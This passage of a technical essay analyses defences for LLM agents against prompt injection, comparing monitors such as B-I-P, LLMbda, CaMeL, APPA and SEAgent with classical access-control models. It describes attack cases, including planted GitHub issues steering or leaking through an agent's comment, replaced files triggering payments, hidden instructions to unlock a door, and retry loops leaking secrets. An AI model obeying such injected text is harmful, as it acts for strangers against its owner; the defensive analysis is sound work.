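Shi and colleagues say their theorem is about which actions run and doesn't show that the agent's beliefs are correct. They also propose logging the cited beliefs and their trust values. An auditor could use the log to confirm that the monitor followed the rule, but not that the justifications were complete.

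### One run or two

An auditor can check the theorem's guarantee one run at a time, so despite its name, the theorem isn't a noninterference result. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, which is a condition on sets of runs. It requires the protected outputs to stay the same across runs that differ only in the strangers' inputs.

Suppose the owner asks the agent to thank one of the week's contributors in a public comment and gives it a trusted list with two names, Ana and Ben. With no issues open, the agent thanks Ana. When a stranger opens an issue praising Ben, the agent thanks Ben. In both runs it cites only the owner's request and the list, and the owner approves the comment because either name is fine. Each run satisfies Shi and colleagues' theorem, but the two together violate noninterference because the stranger's issue changed the comment.

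Complete justifications would prevent this but still wouldn't give noninterference. The agent would have to cite the issue, so the monitor would block it from thanking Ben. With no issue, the agent would still thank Ana. The stranger could no longer choose the name but could prevent the comment by opening an issue.

Conversely, B-I-P can block an agent that satisfies noninterference. For example, an agent may post the same comment whatever strangers write, but B-I-P blocks the comment if the agent lists a stranger's issue among its reasons.

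### A noninterference theorem for agents

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a theorem that does compare runs. They define LLMbda, a small language for programming agents, based on the lambda calculus, a minimal model of computation. A program can send messages to a language model, copy or clear the conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value has a label, and the conversation's label combines the labels of all the messages sent in it. The model's reply inherits the conversation's label, so the model doesn't have to identify which messages influenced the reply.

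Their theorem has to deal with random outputs and with runs that never finish, including those that the policy stops. Take two starting points that differ only in untrusted data. Let $\mu_0(q)$ and $\mu_1(q)$ be the probabilities that each one finishes with result $q$, as seen by an observer who sees only trusted data. The theorem guarantees that some $\omega$ satisfies

$$\mu_0(q) \le \omega(q), \qquad \mu_1(q) \le \omega(q), \qquad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1$$

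Suppose that without an issue, the agent thanks Ana 60% of the time and Ben 40%. With the issue, it thanks Ana 50% of the time and Ben 30%, and the policy stops the other 20% of runs. The theorem allows this, since $\omega$ can be 0.6 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben. But if the issue changed the split to 30% for Ana and 70% for Ben, the values of $\omega$ would have to add up to at least $0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3$, so the theorem rules that out.

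A stranger can therefore stop a run but can't otherwise influence its trusted results. Garby and colleagues also show that the distance between the two distributions is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the permitted example, the distance and the average probability are both 10%.

The proof uses a second way of running each program, which replaces a computation with a dummy value as soon as the label shows that the observer shouldn't see the result. This version gives the same distribution for both starting points, because it skips everything that differs between them. It also reaches each result at least as often as the original, so its distribution can serve as $\omega$. The proofs were checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and the interpreter that runs the agents is also written in Lean.

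Like Shi and colleagues, they depend on correct initial labels and on checks at the sensitive tools, rather than on the agent to report its reasons. Their theorem also covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes during a run.

### Leaks in systems with weaker guarantees

Garby and colleagues argue that developers easily get information-flow control wrong without such a theorem. CaMeL, which has no comparable theorem, raises a variable's label only on the branch that a program takes. Garby and colleagues show how this can leak information by adapting Fenton's example to a bank account. A program clears a public flag only if the balance is below a threshold, then sends an email if the flag is still set. When the balance is high, the program doesn't clear the flag, so the flag keeps its public label and the email reveals that the customer is rich.

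The ordinary Python loop that retries a failed CaMeL program also leaks information. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop doesn't track that dependence. An attacker who can influence repeated attempts could extract a whole secret one bit at a time. LLMbda's theorem permits a leak through stopped runs too, but the untracked loop is worse because it lets the leak repeat freely.

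FIDES has a noninterference theorem, but it applies only to one fixed agent loop, and its confidentiality guarantee covers only direct data flows. Garby and colleagues also criticize FIDES's exception for yes-or-no answers and short lists, because an auditor looking at one run can't tell an intended release from a leak.

LLMbda has its own exception, an explicit `endorse` command that marks untrusted data as trusted. Endorsement reduces protection against untrusted data by design, but Garby and colleagues prove that it can't weaken the protection of secrets. In their test agent, the model writes any endorsements into its plan before it reads untrusted text. The agent first debugs the plan on made-up data, so error messages from real data can't affect the plan.

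They tested the agent on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, repeating each task three times. These are the completion rates without attacks:

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent, labels enforced | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policies enforced | 37.5% | 37.5% |

With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, which is too large to rank the top two rows. Part of the LLMbda agent's advantage over CaMeL with policies enforced comes from endorsement. Without endorsement, the MiMo agent's completion rate fell to 54.2%.

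Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the user told the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had endorsed those contents in advance, so the labels couldn't stop the payment. About two-thirds of the task and attack combinations provide little evidence about the labels, because the attack needed a tool call that wouldn't appear in a plan for the user's task.

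### What a person has to see

When a B-I-P monitor sends a person a request to approve a high-risk action, the person's approval is an endorsement. The theorem doesn't cover this decision, so the quality of the decision depends on what the request shows.

In Shi and colleagues' trace, the planned comment contains a call to read a private file. If the request displayed the plan in that form, the owner would see the file's name but not the salary in it. The host should read the file first and show the exact text, where it will appear and who can read it. It should also list every untrusted source in the context, because otherwise an issue that the agent left out of its justification would be missing from the request too.

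The approval also needs a limit, because if it raises the label of a piece of data, every later action can use that data as trusted. *APPA* (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra; Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches each approval to one exact call. It labels the agent's context with a set of permitted readers and a trust level. Reading new data can shrink the set or lower the level, but never enlarge the set or raise the level.

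If a call fails its label check, APPA can refer it to an authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. The developer limits in advance what each authority may approve. The authority sees the call with all its arguments filled in. If the authority approves, APPA uses up the approval as it sends the call, and the context keeps its label.

In the honest GitHub run, the owner could approve posting one comment, with its exact text, under one issue. If planted text then led the agent to change a word or post a second comment, the agent would need another approval. An approved call can still affect later calls, because its success may meet a requirement for one of them, such as "notify the manager before issuing a refund".

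Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no call with an unmet release requirement goes ahead without an approval for that exact call. Even an attacker who controls everything the model reads can't forge an approval or exceed an authority's limits. They describe this as "not general noninterference", and a stranger can still influence which requests the owner sees. The theorem guarantees that every exception has a recorded decision behind it, but not that the decision was wise.

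B-I-P could adopt a similar guarantee by sending low-trust, high-risk actions to a person for approval, as its trace suggests. The theorem would then show that no such action runs unless a person has approved that exact call. This is weaker than denying every such action, but it would let the owner approve a reply to a stranger's bug report. It seems the better choice for agents that have to answer strangers, provided that the approval requests are clear and infrequent.

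### Fewer requests for approval

Requiring approval for each call could mean a lot of prompts. APPA reduces them by giving the agent other ways to proceed after a refusal. The agent can complete a missing prerequisite, pass the data through an approved filter, or read untrusted text in a separate branch. A branch starts with the parent's label and can return a value in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level. A stranger can still cause the branch to return a false value, so the developer has to decide whether to trust it.

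APPA also checks a call against the label that the context would have after the call. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step. A monitor that checked only the current label would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. The nested file read in Shi and colleagues' trace raises the same problem.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of agent attacks, and on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office tasks. They observed no successful attacks in 1,320 runs. The agents completed 64–77% of tasks on AgentThreatBench and 87–91% on Bench-Corp. When the researchers removed the suggested ways around a refusal, one model's completion rate on Bench-Corp fell from 88% to 35%, and they still observed no successful attacks.

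On Bench-Corp, two setups based on FIDES completed 36–46% of tasks, and 26–35% of attacks against them succeeded. That comparison favours APPA, because Kravchenko and colleagues configured the FIDES policies themselves and left out several rules the tasks tested, such as exact recipients and required approvals. The runs also repeat a small number of tasks, so zero successful attacks in 1,320 is weaker evidence than it looks. Kravchenko and colleagues leave approval fatigue to future work, so it is unclear how carefully people would read approval requests after the first few dozen.

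### What the revision keeps

The revised B-I-P paper replaces the five-step procedure with the safety margin ratio, $T_B \times T_I / R_P$, and defines its parts as follows:

$$T_B \approx t_{prov} \cdot t_{conf} \cdot t_{cons}, \qquad T_I \approx t_{tool} \cdot t_{return}, \qquad R_P = \max(r_{conf}, r_{rev}, r_{scope})$$

Trust in the belief combines the source's reliability, the model's confidence, and whether repeated reasoning gives consistent answers. Trust in the intent combines the tool's origin and the safety of what it returns. Risk is the highest of three scores: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far the damage could spread.

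The formula no longer includes the list of beliefs behind an action. $T_B$ rates the agent's context window, and $T_I$ rates the tool. Dropping the list avoids the problem of incomplete justifications, but it also removes B-I-P's way of distinguishing a stranger's text that influenced the action from a stranger's text that was merely in the context.

The revision also defines permission as a measure of risk, "not as a pre-existing right". Read literally, this removes the initial permission check, so an agent could take an action nobody had authorized if the ratio was high enough. A host would be safer keeping the check and applying the ratio afterwards.

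The safety theorem is gone as well. The theorem in the revised paper is the undecidability result, which concerns checking an agent in advance. A weaker guarantee still follows from the ratio. If the agent acts without asking, then $T_B \times T_I \ge \theta_{high} \times R_P$. If no trust score exceeds 1, this gives

$$t_{prov} \ge \theta_{high} \times R_P$$

For example, with a threshold of 1.2 and a risk of 0.5, the source score must be at least 0.6. This bound is still a property of single runs, and it applies to one score for the whole context. The revision doesn't specify how to combine scores from several sources, and the bound covers each source only if the host doesn't average them.

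## When the richer model reduces to a classical one

Shi and colleagues claim that B-I-P reduces to classical access control when the monitor ignores the evidence about beliefs. This is plausible because they present B-I-P mainly as a way to organize existing work, and their comparison table matches each part of the model with its closest predecessors.

They don't prove the claim, and whether it holds depends on what counts as ignoring the evidence. The constructions below are mine except where I name a source. They use the December 2025 rules unless I mention the safety margin ratio.

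### What a reduction has to preserve

B-I-P reduces to a classical model when its parts can be set so that it permits exactly the runs the classical model permits. Requiring the two monitors to agree on only one decision would be too weak a standard, because even a plain permission check and the low-water-mark rule agree on the first call of every run, before the agent has read anything untrusted. A stronger standard would also cover administration, meaning who may grant permissions, relabel data or change a threshold.

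Tripunitara and Li (2007), in *A Theory for Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models*, argue for the stronger standard. They describe an access-control scheme as a set of states, a set of queries about each state, and rules for moving between states. For the GitHub agent, a state would include its permissions and the labels on what it has read. One query would be whether the agent may post under issue 12. The state changes when the agent reads an issue or the owner grants it a new permission. A good comparison preserves the answers to both whether a query is true in some reachable state and whether it is true in all of them.

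An access-control model's rules for changing permissions can matter more than the way it represents them. Two early models, by Graham and Denning and by Harrison and colleagues, both store permissions in a matrix. In the Graham-Denning model, a program can efficiently work out whether someone could ever obtain a given right. The Harrison model lets an operator define arbitrary commands for changing the matrix, and no procedure can answer that question for every system.

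Tripunitara and Li also distinguish between an ordinary reduction, which preserves the answers to individual queries, and a state-matching reduction, which preserves the answers to combinations of them. "Can the agent ever read the private file?" and "Can it ever post in public?" are individual queries. "Can it ever do both in the same state?" is a combination, and it's the question that matters for a leak. One simple scheme, in which owners control access to their files and can give ownership away, has an ordinary reduction to RBAC with a published set of administrative rules, but no state-matching reduction.

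Roles can implement owner-controlled access, which led earlier researchers to argue that RBAC is the more expressive model. Tripunitara and Li show that, by the same test, a very basic form of owner-controlled access can implement RBAC. Almost every model would probably pass such a test, so passing it is weak evidence that a model is more expressive.

Shi and colleagues give no rules for administering B-I-P, so the constructions here keep the policy fixed and compare all runs. Let $J$ be the justification after the monitor has verified it, and let $H(\alpha)$ be true if a person approves the action $\alpha$. The December rules then amount to

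$$permit(\alpha) = Perm(\alpha) \wedge \big[\rho(\alpha) = Low \ \vee\ (J \neq \emptyset \wedge \forall b \in J:\ Trust(b) = High \wedge H(\alpha))\big]$$

Two monitors permit the same runs if they start in matching states, give the same answer to each call, and still have matching states after each result comes back.

### Turning the new parts off

If the risk function rates every action Low, the part in square brackets is always true, which leaves $permit(\alpha) = Perm(\alpha)$. The result is RBAC if $Perm$ looks up roles, ABAC if it evaluates a rule over attributes, and a capability system if it checks a token. Labels and justifications no longer affect any decision, so the monitor permits the same runs as the classical check. In the GitHub case, it permits both the honest reply and the leak.

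Ignoring the evidence about beliefs would more naturally mean giving every belief the same trust value. If that value is High, the rule becomes

$$permit(\alpha) = Perm(\alpha) \wedge \big[\rho(\alpha) = Low \ \vee\ (J \neq \emptyset \wedge H(\alpha))\big]$$

This is more than a plain permission check because high-risk actions still need a verifiable justification and a person's approval, much as large payments may need a second signature.

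If every belief has Low trust, the monitor refuses all high-risk actions and allows an action only when $Perm(\alpha) \wedge \rho(\alpha) = Low$. This is an ordinary permission list with the high-risk actions removed. Constant trust therefore produces a classical model, but only if the constant is Low.

Shi and colleagues also say that their enforcement reduces to static least privilege if an operator makes justifications optional or chooses a trust function that isn't monotone. This seems right about the protection an operator can still count on, but it isn't a true reduction, because a monitor with such a trust function still refuses some calls that a permission list would allow, even if an attacker can get around the refusals.

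In the revised version, however, fixing all trust scores at 1 makes the safety margin ratio $1/R_P$. With thresholds of 1.0 and 1.2, the agent acts without asking if the risk is at most 0.83 and asks a person if it is higher, and the monitor never refuses. If the operator also drops the permission check, as the revision's definition of permission suggests, the same limits apply to every user. To recover RBAC, the operator has to keep the role check and set both thresholds to 1 or less.

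### Recovering Biba's rule

The low-water-mark rule requires more settings:

- Every label is either trusted or untrusted.
- Trust depends only on the source. The evidence threshold $\theta$ is zero, so the strength of the evidence never matters.
- The justification lists everything the agent has read since the session began, including the user's request.
- An action is high-risk if it changes a trusted object or invokes a trusted tool. All other actions, including reads, are low-risk.
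- The monitor skips the human step, so $H(\alpha)$ is always true.

With $U$ for untrusted and $T$ for trusted, the rule becomes

$$permit(\alpha) = Perm(\alpha) \wedge \big[il(target) = U \ \vee\ \text{everything the agent has read is } T\big]$$

Under low-water-mark, the agent's level is the minimum of the levels of everything it has read, and it may modify or invoke a target only if the target's level is no higher than its own. With two levels, this is the condition in brackets. Both monitors start with only trusted text. Each read adds a label to B-I-P's list and includes the same label in Biba's minimum, and writes change neither. The two monitors therefore permit the same runs, apart from the permission check. If $Perm$ allows everything, B-I-P reduces to the low-water-mark rule, and if $Perm$ looks up roles, B-I-P applies both that rule and the role check.

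Shi and colleagues describe something close to this construction when they discuss taint tracking. They write that if the host carries a taint from untrusted input through the agent's beliefs and plans, the permission check becomes a simple rule that rejects any tainted high-risk request.

Two of the settings are easy to get wrong, and one is the list of everything the agent has read. Agents on long tasks often summarize old parts of their context to save space. If the justification lists only what is in the current context, the stranger's issue disappears from the list once the agent summarizes it, although it may still influence the agent through the summary. Under the low-water-mark rule, the agent would stay untrusted even after summarizing the issue.

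The other, the link between risk and the target's integrity, closes a gap in the December rules. Under those rules, an agent could save a planted instruction in a local file and later read it back as the owner's own note. Saving that instruction to a trusted file is now high-risk, so the monitor refuses it.

The December rules can't reproduce Biba's rule with three levels, though. Suppose the levels are untrusted, reviewed and trusted, and the lowest level the agent has read is reviewed. Biba lets it change reviewed objects but not trusted ones. In B-I-P, both changes have to be classed as high-risk, because Biba refuses both once the agent has read untrusted text. But the monitor treats high-risk actions with the same justification alike, so it must allow both changes or refuse both.

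The revised version can handle any number of levels. Shi and colleagues also write its rule as $R_P(\alpha) \le \mathcal{T}$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the total trust, which has the same form as Biba's $il(o) \le il(s)$. For example, three levels can have the values 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, with the source score set to the lowest value the agent has read, the risk set to the target's value, and the other trust factors and both thresholds set to 1. After the agent reads reviewed text, the ratio is $0.5/0.5 = 1$ for a reviewed target, so the action is allowed, and $0.5/1.0 = 0.5$ for a trusted target, so the action is not allowed.

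Shortening a justification never blocks a run that the monitor would allow with the full one. If every belief in $J_2$ has High trust, so does every belief in any non-empty part $J_1$ of $J_2$. Shortening can also allow more runs. One is the honest GitHub run, when the justification lists only the owner's request and the file. Another is the attack, if the agent leaves out the planted issue. At these settings, B-I-P differs from a rule from the 1970s only in who shortens the justification and how accurately they do it.

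### Labels as attributes

If the monitor stores the agent's labels, justification and trust values as attributes, the B-I-P formula is a rule over those attributes, and every B-I-P decision is an ABAC decision.

That is true but not very informative, because an operator can call anything a monitor uses an attribute. Here the comparison has the same weakness as the ones Tripunitara and Li criticize. The important part is how the attributes change between requests. If $\sigma_t$ is the label on the agent's context before call $t$ and $r_t$ is the result of that call, the monitor needs an update rule such as

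$$\sigma_{t+1} = \sigma_t \sqcup label(r_t)$$

The standard definition of ABAC doesn't include such a rule. Two runs show why a monitor without one can't match B-I-P or Biba:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| First call | `read_issue` on an issue by a stranger | `read_issue` on an issue by the owner |
| Second call | Post "Fixed in the next release" under issue 7 | Post "Fixed in the next release" under issue 7 |
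| ABAC with fixed attributes | Same answer as in run B | Same answer as in run A |
| Low-water-mark | Refuses the post | Allows the post |

If the user, the agent, the time and everything about issue 7 are the same in both runs, an ABAC rule with fixed attributes has the same inputs at the second call, so it cannot refuse the post in run A and allow it in run B. The same limit applies to fixed roles and tokens issued in advance. Adding one attribute, the lowest level the agent has read so far, solves the problem if the monitor updates that attribute after every read.

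That attribute still can't separate the original attack from the honest run, because a stranger wrote the issue in both.

The closest classical model with such updates is usage control, which Park and Sandhu set out in *The UCON_ABC Usage Control Model* (2004). It has mutable attributes, which the system can change before, during or after an access, and obligations, which somebody must fulfil before or during the access, such as accepting a licence. B-I-P's labels and trust values would be mutable attributes, and the justification and the person's approval would be obligations. Usage control can also recheck an access in progress, but B-I-P decides only once, before the action starts. It therefore couldn't stop a long upload if the owner reported halfway through that one of its sources was forged.

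### SEAgent

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system that combines ABAC with integrity labels from Biba and privacy labels from Bell-LaPadula, the corresponding model for secrecy.

Each tool has labels for five attributes: whether it acts locally, externally or on the physical world; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether its output is trusted or "unfiltered"; and whether that output is personal. Agents and document databases have labels too. In the tests, a language model proposed the labels and a person corrected them.

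While the agent works, SEAgent maintains a graph of the user, agents, tools and databases, with an arrow wherever information passes from one to another. Before each tool call, it looks for forbidden paths in the graph. Its main policy against prompt injection refuses a call to tool $B$ if both of these hold:

- There is a path to $B$ from an external tool with unfiltered output.
- $B$ writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity.

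For a single agent, such a path exists as soon as the agent has read from the external tool and tries to call $B$, whatever it has done with the text in between. The policy therefore gives the same decisions as a two-level low-water-mark rule, with $B$'s sensitivity in place of the target's integrity. The graph serves as a mutable attribute because it records what the agent has read, although Ji and colleagues list static attributes as a limitation.

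Paths can also run through several agents. In one test case, a user installs a web search agent that contains hidden instructions to have the front door unlocked. The agent has no tool for this, so it asks the smart-lock agent, which has one. SEAgent labels the search agent unfiltered and the unlocking tool highly sensitive, finds the path between them, and refuses the call.

In the GitHub case, `read_issue` would be external and unfiltered. If the operator rated `post_comment` as moderately sensitive, SEAgent would block both the leak and the honest reply. A separate privacy policy against sending out sensitive personal data wouldn't apply to a comment, because it covers only the email tool.

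Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that puts each tool under a separate language model. They used AgentDojo to test protection and API-Bank, a benchmark of everyday tool use, to test how well the agents did harmless tasks:

| Measure | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
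| Correct calls, tasks with one tool | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Correct calls, tasks with two tools | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| Correct calls, tasks with three or more tools | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |
| Harmless tasks flagged, one tool | | 5.3% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks flagged, two tools | | 18.3% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks flagged, three or more tools | | 5.9% | 5.1% |

No attack succeeded on an extended version of InjecAgent either. Checking the policies took a few thousandths of a second.

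The few false alarms are less reassuring because they came from a different benchmark than the attacks. Costa and colleagues found that a label monitor kept an ordinary agent from completing most of its work on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, and SEAgent's main policy restricts an agent in much the same way. Ji and colleagues also tested groups of agents, but without the labels and policies, so those results don't show how often SEAgent would block legitimate cooperation.

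SEAgent flagged only two harmless tasks on API-Bank. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say an operator could avoid this by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, though, so I would rather have the two false alarms.

SEAgent limits label creep by clearing the graph and the agents' contexts after each round, which is one user request and the resulting work. Otherwise a web search in the morning could block an unrelated task in the afternoon. A language model selects log entries to carry into the next round but can't rewrite them. The system then restores the graph's arrows for those entries, so a stranger's text keeps its label. This resembles restarting an agent under Biba's rule and reloading only what it needs.

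Two design choices weaken the result in practice. SEAgent allows any call that doesn't match a policy, so it won't stop a harmful call that the policies fail to cover. And when a policy requires SEAgent to ask the user, the user can choose to always allow that pattern, which adds a permanent exception.

### A role for every label state

RBAC can also represent labels and enforce a lattice policy over them. Osborn, Sandhu and Munawer (2000) did this by giving each label a reading role and a writing role, with constraints that keep the two matched within a session.

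An agent under the two-level low-water-mark rule needs only two RBAC roles. The trusted role includes `post_comment`, and the untrusted role doesn't. The host starts the session with the trusted role and switches to the untrusted one when the agent reads a stranger's issue. This permits the same runs as the original rule only if the host controls the switch and the agent can't switch back. RBAC has no rule for the switch, so integrity depends on the host's switching program.

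If the host tracks sources separately, the number of label states grows exponentially with the number of sources. An agent may or may not have read each of $n$ outside sources, so there are $2^n$ possible states. Suppose there are also $n$ tools, and the host blocks tool $i$ for any agent that has read source $i$. Any two states differ on at least one source, so they permit different sets of tools. A host that gives each state its own role needs $2^n$ roles, which is 8 for three sources and 1,048,576 for twenty.

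RBAC allows several active roles at once, so the host could avoid most of this by creating one role for each tool and deactivating role $i$ when the agent reads source $i$. That takes only $n$ roles, although they can still be active in $2^n$ combinations. More generally, the host needs one role for each different requirement its tools impose. A project where every public action has the same requirement needs one such role, however many people write issues.

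### Tokens issued after a flow check

A capability system can enforce the same rule if the monitor checks labels before it issues tokens. When the agent asks to post a comment, the monitor checks what the agent has read. If the check passes, the monitor issues a single-use token for that exact comment. The `post_comment` tool then only has to check the token. AgentCap similarly looks at the origin of certain arguments before it issues a token.

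To match low-water-mark on all runs, the host must also cancel unused tokens when the agent reads something untrusted. Otherwise the agent could obtain a token, read a stranger's issue, and then use the token. The stranger could not affect the comment's text, because the agent fixed it before reading the issue, but could still influence whether and when the comment appears.

Boebert objected in 1984 to enforcing flow rules with capabilities, arguing that an unmodified capability machine can't keep secrets from flowing to people without clearance. In his example, an uncleared program takes a token that permits writing to a public file and stores it where everyone can read it. A program with clearance may read public data, so it can pick up the token and use it to write secrets into the public file, which breaks the policy even though each read was allowed.

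For integrity, the argument is reversed. Suppose a trusted agent saves a token for `post_comment` in a trusted note. Biba's low-water-mark rule lets an untrusted agent read trusted notes, so the untrusted agent copies the token and posts under the owner's name.

Kain and Landwehr replied in *On Access Checking in Capability-Based Systems* (1987) that capability systems differ in when they check a policy. A system can enforce flow rules if it also compares labels when a program acquires or uses a token. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro challenged the assumption that tokens are data, which anyone with read access can copy. In systems that keep tokens separate from data, reading a file never gives the reader a token.

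Boebert's assumption holds for an agent whose tokens appear as text in its context, because the model can copy a token into a note or message like any other string. The host can avoid this problem by keeping the tokens outside the model and attaching them to its calls, or by making copied tokens useless.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) takes the second approach. Its broker sits between agents and tools and ties each short-lived token to the identity of the program that received it. When one agent delegates to another, the new token can only be narrower. For each call, the broker checks the token's signature, the caller's identity, the token's limits, and whether it has been revoked. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in testing and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision. A stolen token worked in a test where the attacker could also present the victim's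 identity, so the design depends on those identities being hard to fake.

They also simulated 2,000 random delegations among 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average with the broker and all 8,100 with one broad credential. This difference mostly follows from how the two designs work, and both researchers work for a company that sells this type of product. None of the broker's checks depends on what the agent has read, so a planted issue could still lead the agent to misuse whatever authority the task needs, unless the host adds the label check before the broker issues a token.

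### What doesn't reduce

Some forms of graded trust can't be lattice labels. In a lattice, an action may depend on two inputs together exactly when it may depend on each one alone:

$$A \sqcup B \sqsubseteq C \iff A \sqsubseteq C \text{ and } B \sqsubseteq C$$

Trust scores behave like lattice labels only if the score for several beliefs is the minimum of their individual scores. The beliefs then meet a threshold together exactly when each meets it alone. Multiplying the scores can reject beliefs that each pass alone. If an action needs a trust of 0.7 and two beliefs each score 0.8, their product is 0.64, which is too low. Averaging can accept a belief that fails alone. A belief that scores 0.4 passes alongside one that scores 1.0, because the average is 0.7.

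Offsets inside the safety margin ratio are less of an obstacle than they first appear. Let $s$ be the lowest source score in the context, with the model's confidence and consistency scores fixed at 1. Then

$$\frac{s \times T_I}{R_P} \ge \theta \iff s \ge \frac{\theta \times R_P}{T_I}$$

If the operator fixes $T_I$ and $R_P$ for each tool, the right-hand side is the integrity level that the tool requires. For example, with a threshold of 1, a risk of 0.5 and an intent score of 0.8, the required source score is 0.625. The check is then Biba's rule with an unusual way of choosing levels. The reduction fails if the monitor lets the model's confidence vary, because confidence can rise as the agent reads more, while a low-water-mark level can only fall.

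ABAC can express all of these formulas because its rules can use any calculation over attributes. So although graded trust goes beyond Biba, ABAC with updates can express it.

Human judgement is harder to capture in a rule. The monitor can record the owner's approval of a comment as an attribute after the owner decides, but no rule over the other attributes predicts that decision. The owner might approve one thank-you comment and reject another with the same labels because it sounds sarcastic. Two monitors with a human approval step permit the same runs only if the person gives the same answers in both.

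Noninterference compares runs, but a monitor observes only the run that happens, so no monitor setting corresponds to noninterference. Even the queries of Tripunitara and Li concern one state at a time. According to Costa and colleagues, taint tracking can enforce a combination of two weaker properties, safety (no single run contains a forbidden step) and explicit secrecy (which covers only direct data flows). Still, if two monitors permit exactly the same runs of the same agent, strangers have the same influence under both. A true reduction therefore keeps whatever noninterference the classical monitor provided.

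### One model or two checks

ABAC can express so many kinds of policy that an operator could write everything as one large rule. *A Unified Attribute-Based Access Control Model Covering DAC, MAC and RBAC* (Jin, Krishnan and Sandhu, 2012) takes a similar approach and configures a single attribute-based model to express owner-controlled, lattice-based and role-based policies.

*Flow-Limited Authorization* (2015), by Arden, Liu and Myers, unifies authority and information flow more deeply by treating statements about who trusts whom as information, which may be secret and may be open to an attacker's influence. Suppose the host gets its list of trusted collaborators from a wiki page that anyone can edit. A stranger could add their own name, and the host would then label their issues as trusted. The role check and the label check would both work correctly and still allow the attack. Flow-limited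 authorization labels the trust relationships themselves, so the host can't base a decision that requires the owner's integrity on a list a stranger could have changed. None of B-I-P's four label fields applies to the policy itself.

Surapani and colleagues prefer to keep their delegation and provenance graphs separate, arguing that mixing them obscures the analysis. Their notation is a shared vocabulary rather than a formal model, so it doesn't specify how to combine the results from the two graphs.

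Rating every action as low-risk removes the check on influence and leaves only the check on authority. Putting everything on the permission list removes the check on authority and leaves the check on influence, which is Biba's rule. For most deployments, I think two separate checks are easier to test and explain than one large rule. The operator then has to protect the policy data separately, which is the problem that flow-limited authorization addresses.

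The table lists the settings and the models they produce. Every match assumes a fixed policy.

| Setting | Resulting model | How far the match goes |
|---|---|---|
| Every action is low-risk | RBAC, ABAC or capabilities, depending on the permission check | All runs |
| Every belief has High trust | A permission check, plus a justification and human approval for high-risk actions | No match with a plain permission check |
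| Every belief has Low trust | A permission list without the high-risk actions | All runs |
| Two levels, trust from source alone, everything read in the justification, risk from the target's integrity, no human step | Low-water-mark, together with the permission check | All runs |
| The same, with a shorter justification | A more permissive rule than low-water-mark | Includes every run that low-water-mark permits |
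| Safety margin ratio with the lowest source score, risk from the target's level, all other trust factors at 1 and both thresholds at 1 | Low-water-mark with any number of levels | All runs |
| Labels and trust as attributes that the monitor updates | ABAC with mutable attributes, similar to usage control | All runs, given the same updates and human answers |
| Label states as roles that the host switches | RBAC with an added switching rule | All runs, with up to $2^n$ states for $n$ sources |
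| Single-use tokens after a label check, cancelled when the agent reads untrusted text | Capabilities with an added flow check | All runs |
| Trust multiplied or averaged over several beliefs | ABAC with numerical attributes | No match with any lattice model |
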